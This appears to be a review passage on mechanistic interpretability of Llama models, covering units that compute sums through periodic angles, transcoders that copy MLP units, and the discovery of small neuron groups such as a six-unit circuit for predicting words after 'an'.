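In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. When they copied the relevant part of the model's activity from a months question into an unrelated sum, the model gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

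To find the units responsible, they didn't use activation × gradient. They first trained a search for the few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, meaning that copying those directions from one prompt to another changes the answer as expected. Then they looked in layer 18 for units whose output weights lie largely along these directions. They found 28 for ordinary sums, out of 14,336 in the layer. Searching separately for months, weekdays and hours turned up only one unit that was not among the 28. They then tested the 28 units by ablation:

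| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 units kept in layer 18 | The 28 units set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

Each of the 28 units has an activation that rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A unit with period 10 responds alike to 4, 14 and 24, so it carries information about the last digit. Units with the same period work together, and their combined output points to an angle that represents the sum within that period. A trigonometric identity shows why units that multiply two sums are well suited to this:

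cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

The angle for the sum of two numbers can be computed from products of one quantity that depends on the first number's angle and another that depends on the second's. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 units read mainly one number through the gate and the other through the second weighted sum. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this division lets the model use the units' multiplication.

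None of these units detects a particular answer such as 14. Two of them come close to being detectors of a simple property, since they distinguish odd sums from even ones. Setting just those two to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. The set as a whole is more like a recoder, since it re-expresses two numbers as a list of angles from which later layers can extract the sum. This recoding is precise, and the model reuses it for quite different questions.

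The list of 28 units is probably incomplete. Feucht and colleagues chose the cutoff by eye. When they kept only these units, most of the model's errors were on large numbers, which suggests that they missed some units with long periods. They studied only one model and didn't test subtraction, such as finding the month four months before July.

### Units copied by learned dictionaries

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found some of the same units using transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what a layer of units does to its input, using a few active items from a large dictionary. In 13 transcoders, many items had nearly the same input and output weights as one of the model's own units. These copies typically accounted for about half of the dictionary's activity in late layers, but were far fewer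 in early layers. Some of the copies matched the addition units, and removing their contributions lowered accuracy on sums from 94% to 31%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts. For most dictionary sizes, more than half of the items that appeared in both transcoders were copies of the model's units. The units therefore seem to be a more stable description of these layers than most of what a transcoder adds. But copying a unit is also an easy way to imitate its layer, so the copies don't show that each unit has one meaning.

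At their highest activations, the units were about as easy to interpret as the dictionary items, but over a broader range they were clearly harder. Units were also poor detectors of specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the unit and the dictionary item that best predicted it, then checked whether each responded most strongly to that phrase. The dictionary items did for 76% of the phrases, and the units did for almost none. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three of the active units also responded to unrelated things, whereas some dictionary items combined two to four units into a cleaner signal for red.

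### Searching without a chosen task

All these circuits began with a behaviour that researchers had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, reversed the order. They searched for groups of units that Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly uses together, then asked what each group does. The search has three steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, score every unit by the size of activation × gradient at the last token. Keep the top five in each of the first 30 layers.
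2. Link two units if they appear together much more often than their separate frequencies predict.
3. Divide the resulting network of links into tightly connected groups, at six levels of fineness, and keep groups of up to 128 units.

The second step keeps units from being linked to everything just because they are common. If two units each appear for 1% of the prompts, they should appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. Shilov and colleagues required an excess of at least eight standard deviations, or about 250 extra prompts in this example.

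They tested the groups on another ten million prompts. The tests compare the model's probabilities p for the next token with the altered model's probabilities q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

If the intact model is certain of the next token, D depends only on the probability that the altered model gives that token. A value of 0.2 then means that the probability has fallen to 82%, and a value of 0.7 means that it has fallen to about half. A group explains a prompt, for a chosen set of layers, if it passes three tests:

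| Test | Units set to zero in those layers | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | The group | D of at least 0.7 |
| The layers are necessary | All except a few "always-on" units | D of at least 0.7 |
| The group is sufficient | All except the group and the always-on units | D of at most 0.2 |

Without the second test, a group could seem sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction. Always-on units are those that scored in the top five of their layer for more than a fifth of all prompts.

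Sufficiency has a narrow meaning here because the units in all the other layers keep working, as do the attention heads, which move information between tokens. The researchers also changed activations only at the last token of the prompt. A group that passes can therefore replace the other units in its layers at that token, but it can't produce the behaviour alone.

### Six units for "an"

One group of six units, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but without the group it is "crucial".

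Shilov and colleagues tested whether the group handles "an" in general by sampling 8,000 prompts ending in that word, whether or not the group had passed its tests on them. Removing the six units gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random units usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only those six units and four always-on units, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The group is also specific to "an", since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed its tests ended in that article.

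Removing every unit in the six layers except the always-on ones gave a median of only 3.15, so removing six units did more damage than removing nearly all of them. One possible reason is what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the remaining units may promote words such as "crucial" once the "an" signal is gone. Spoofing doesn't weaken the sufficiency result, because misleading the later layers would make the prediction worse, and the prediction survived.

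Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 combinations of the six units on 100 prompts, with the other units in those layers set to zero apart from the always-on ones:

| Units kept from the group | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
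| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The unit in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it acts alone, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement "redundant voting". Like the duplicate curve detectors described earlier, these units would look unimportant if they were removed one at a time. As a group they meet both conditions for a feature detector, because they act almost exclusively on one pattern and the model's prediction depends on them.

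Some groups of units are not redundant. In one group of seven that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one unit raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much the groups explain

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Stricter requirements reduce the figure:

| Requirement | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| A group explains at least one layer | 10.3% |
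| A group of at most 16 units explains at least one layer | 6.7% |
| One group explains at least four layers | 8.7% |
| One group explains at least 12 layers | 3.3% |

As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues swapped units at random between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts and the real ones about 10%. Some shuffled groups may pass because they happen to contain one crucial unit, or because the researchers tried many sets of layers, which gave each group many chances to pass. The real groups had the same number of chances, so luck can't account for their higher coverage.

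The smaller experiment also compared ways of scoring units. Ranking them by activation alone gave groups that covered less than 3% of prompts, no better than the shuffled groups, and ranking them by gradient alone gave groups that covered 6.3%. The units most active on a prompt therefore often do not determine the prediction, which is a problem for audits that describe units only by what activates them strongly.

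The 10.3% figure supports the view that small groups of units are real parts of the model's computation for some frequent behaviours. The groups work on new prompts, removing them has an effect, and many explain several layers at once. The true share could be higher, because the search would miss a group that works across several tokens and could assign a unit to only one group at each level of detail, even if the unit serves several purposes.

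The same figure also means that for about 90% of prompts the search didn't explain even one layer's contribution, and for the rest it usually explained only part of the computation. Most of what it found is simple. A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by function. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 42% of them, and another 20% suppressed particular words, such as "fraction". Grammar groups were 3% of the total but accounted for 15% of the prompts that these groups explained. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, accounted for 3% of those prompts, or less than 0.2% of all held-out prompts. Shilov and colleagues speculate that frequent behaviours with precise answers are worth dedicating units to. But frequent behaviours are easier for their method to find, so the results can't test this idea.

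Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models, by taking the top-scoring 10% of units. Removing the units that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's shared units did. The shared units are therefore specific to their tasks. But they made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so most of the units that scored highly for one example did not recur across the task. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features in one of the models gave similar results. Two scoring methods also produced circuits for the same task that had little in common.

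These results are compatible with small reusable groups because Li and Subramani's circuits are so large. In their models, 10% of the units is at least 22,900, and 4% of that is more than 900. A few hundred units might do the same job for every example of a task, while thousands of others make small contributions that depend on the wording. The reusable groups would then exist but would not fully explain any single prediction.

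### Always-on units

Shilov and colleagues found 17 always-on units and excluded them from the groups. These units reached the top five for more than 20% of prompts, compared with about 0.03% if every unit in a layer were equally likely to do so. Arora and colleagues had independently removed 12 units from their circuits because those units appeared for every dataset and at many tokens. Those 12 include three of the four always-on units in the layers of the "an" group.

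These units affect predictions about many different subjects, so they are candidates for general-purpose units and perhaps for recoders, but neither team tested what the units do. Li and Subramani found general-purpose parts at a coarser level. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six of their tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were entire layers of units and three were attention heads. That doesn't show whether any single unit within those layers serves many purposes.

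An always-on unit may be a general-purpose recoder, or it may output nearly the same value for every input and so carry hardly any information, even though setting it to zero does damage. Replacing the unit's activation with its average would help distinguish the two. This should have little effect if the unit is nearly constant, but a larger one if it is a recoder, whose output has to vary with the input.

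Recoders of any kind would also be hard to find with these methods. Shilov and colleagues excluded the most widely used units and linked the rest only if they appeared together unusually often, which favours units with a specific purpose. A unit that contributes a little to almost every prediction would seldom reach the top five in its layer, so it would not appear in any group or among the 17.
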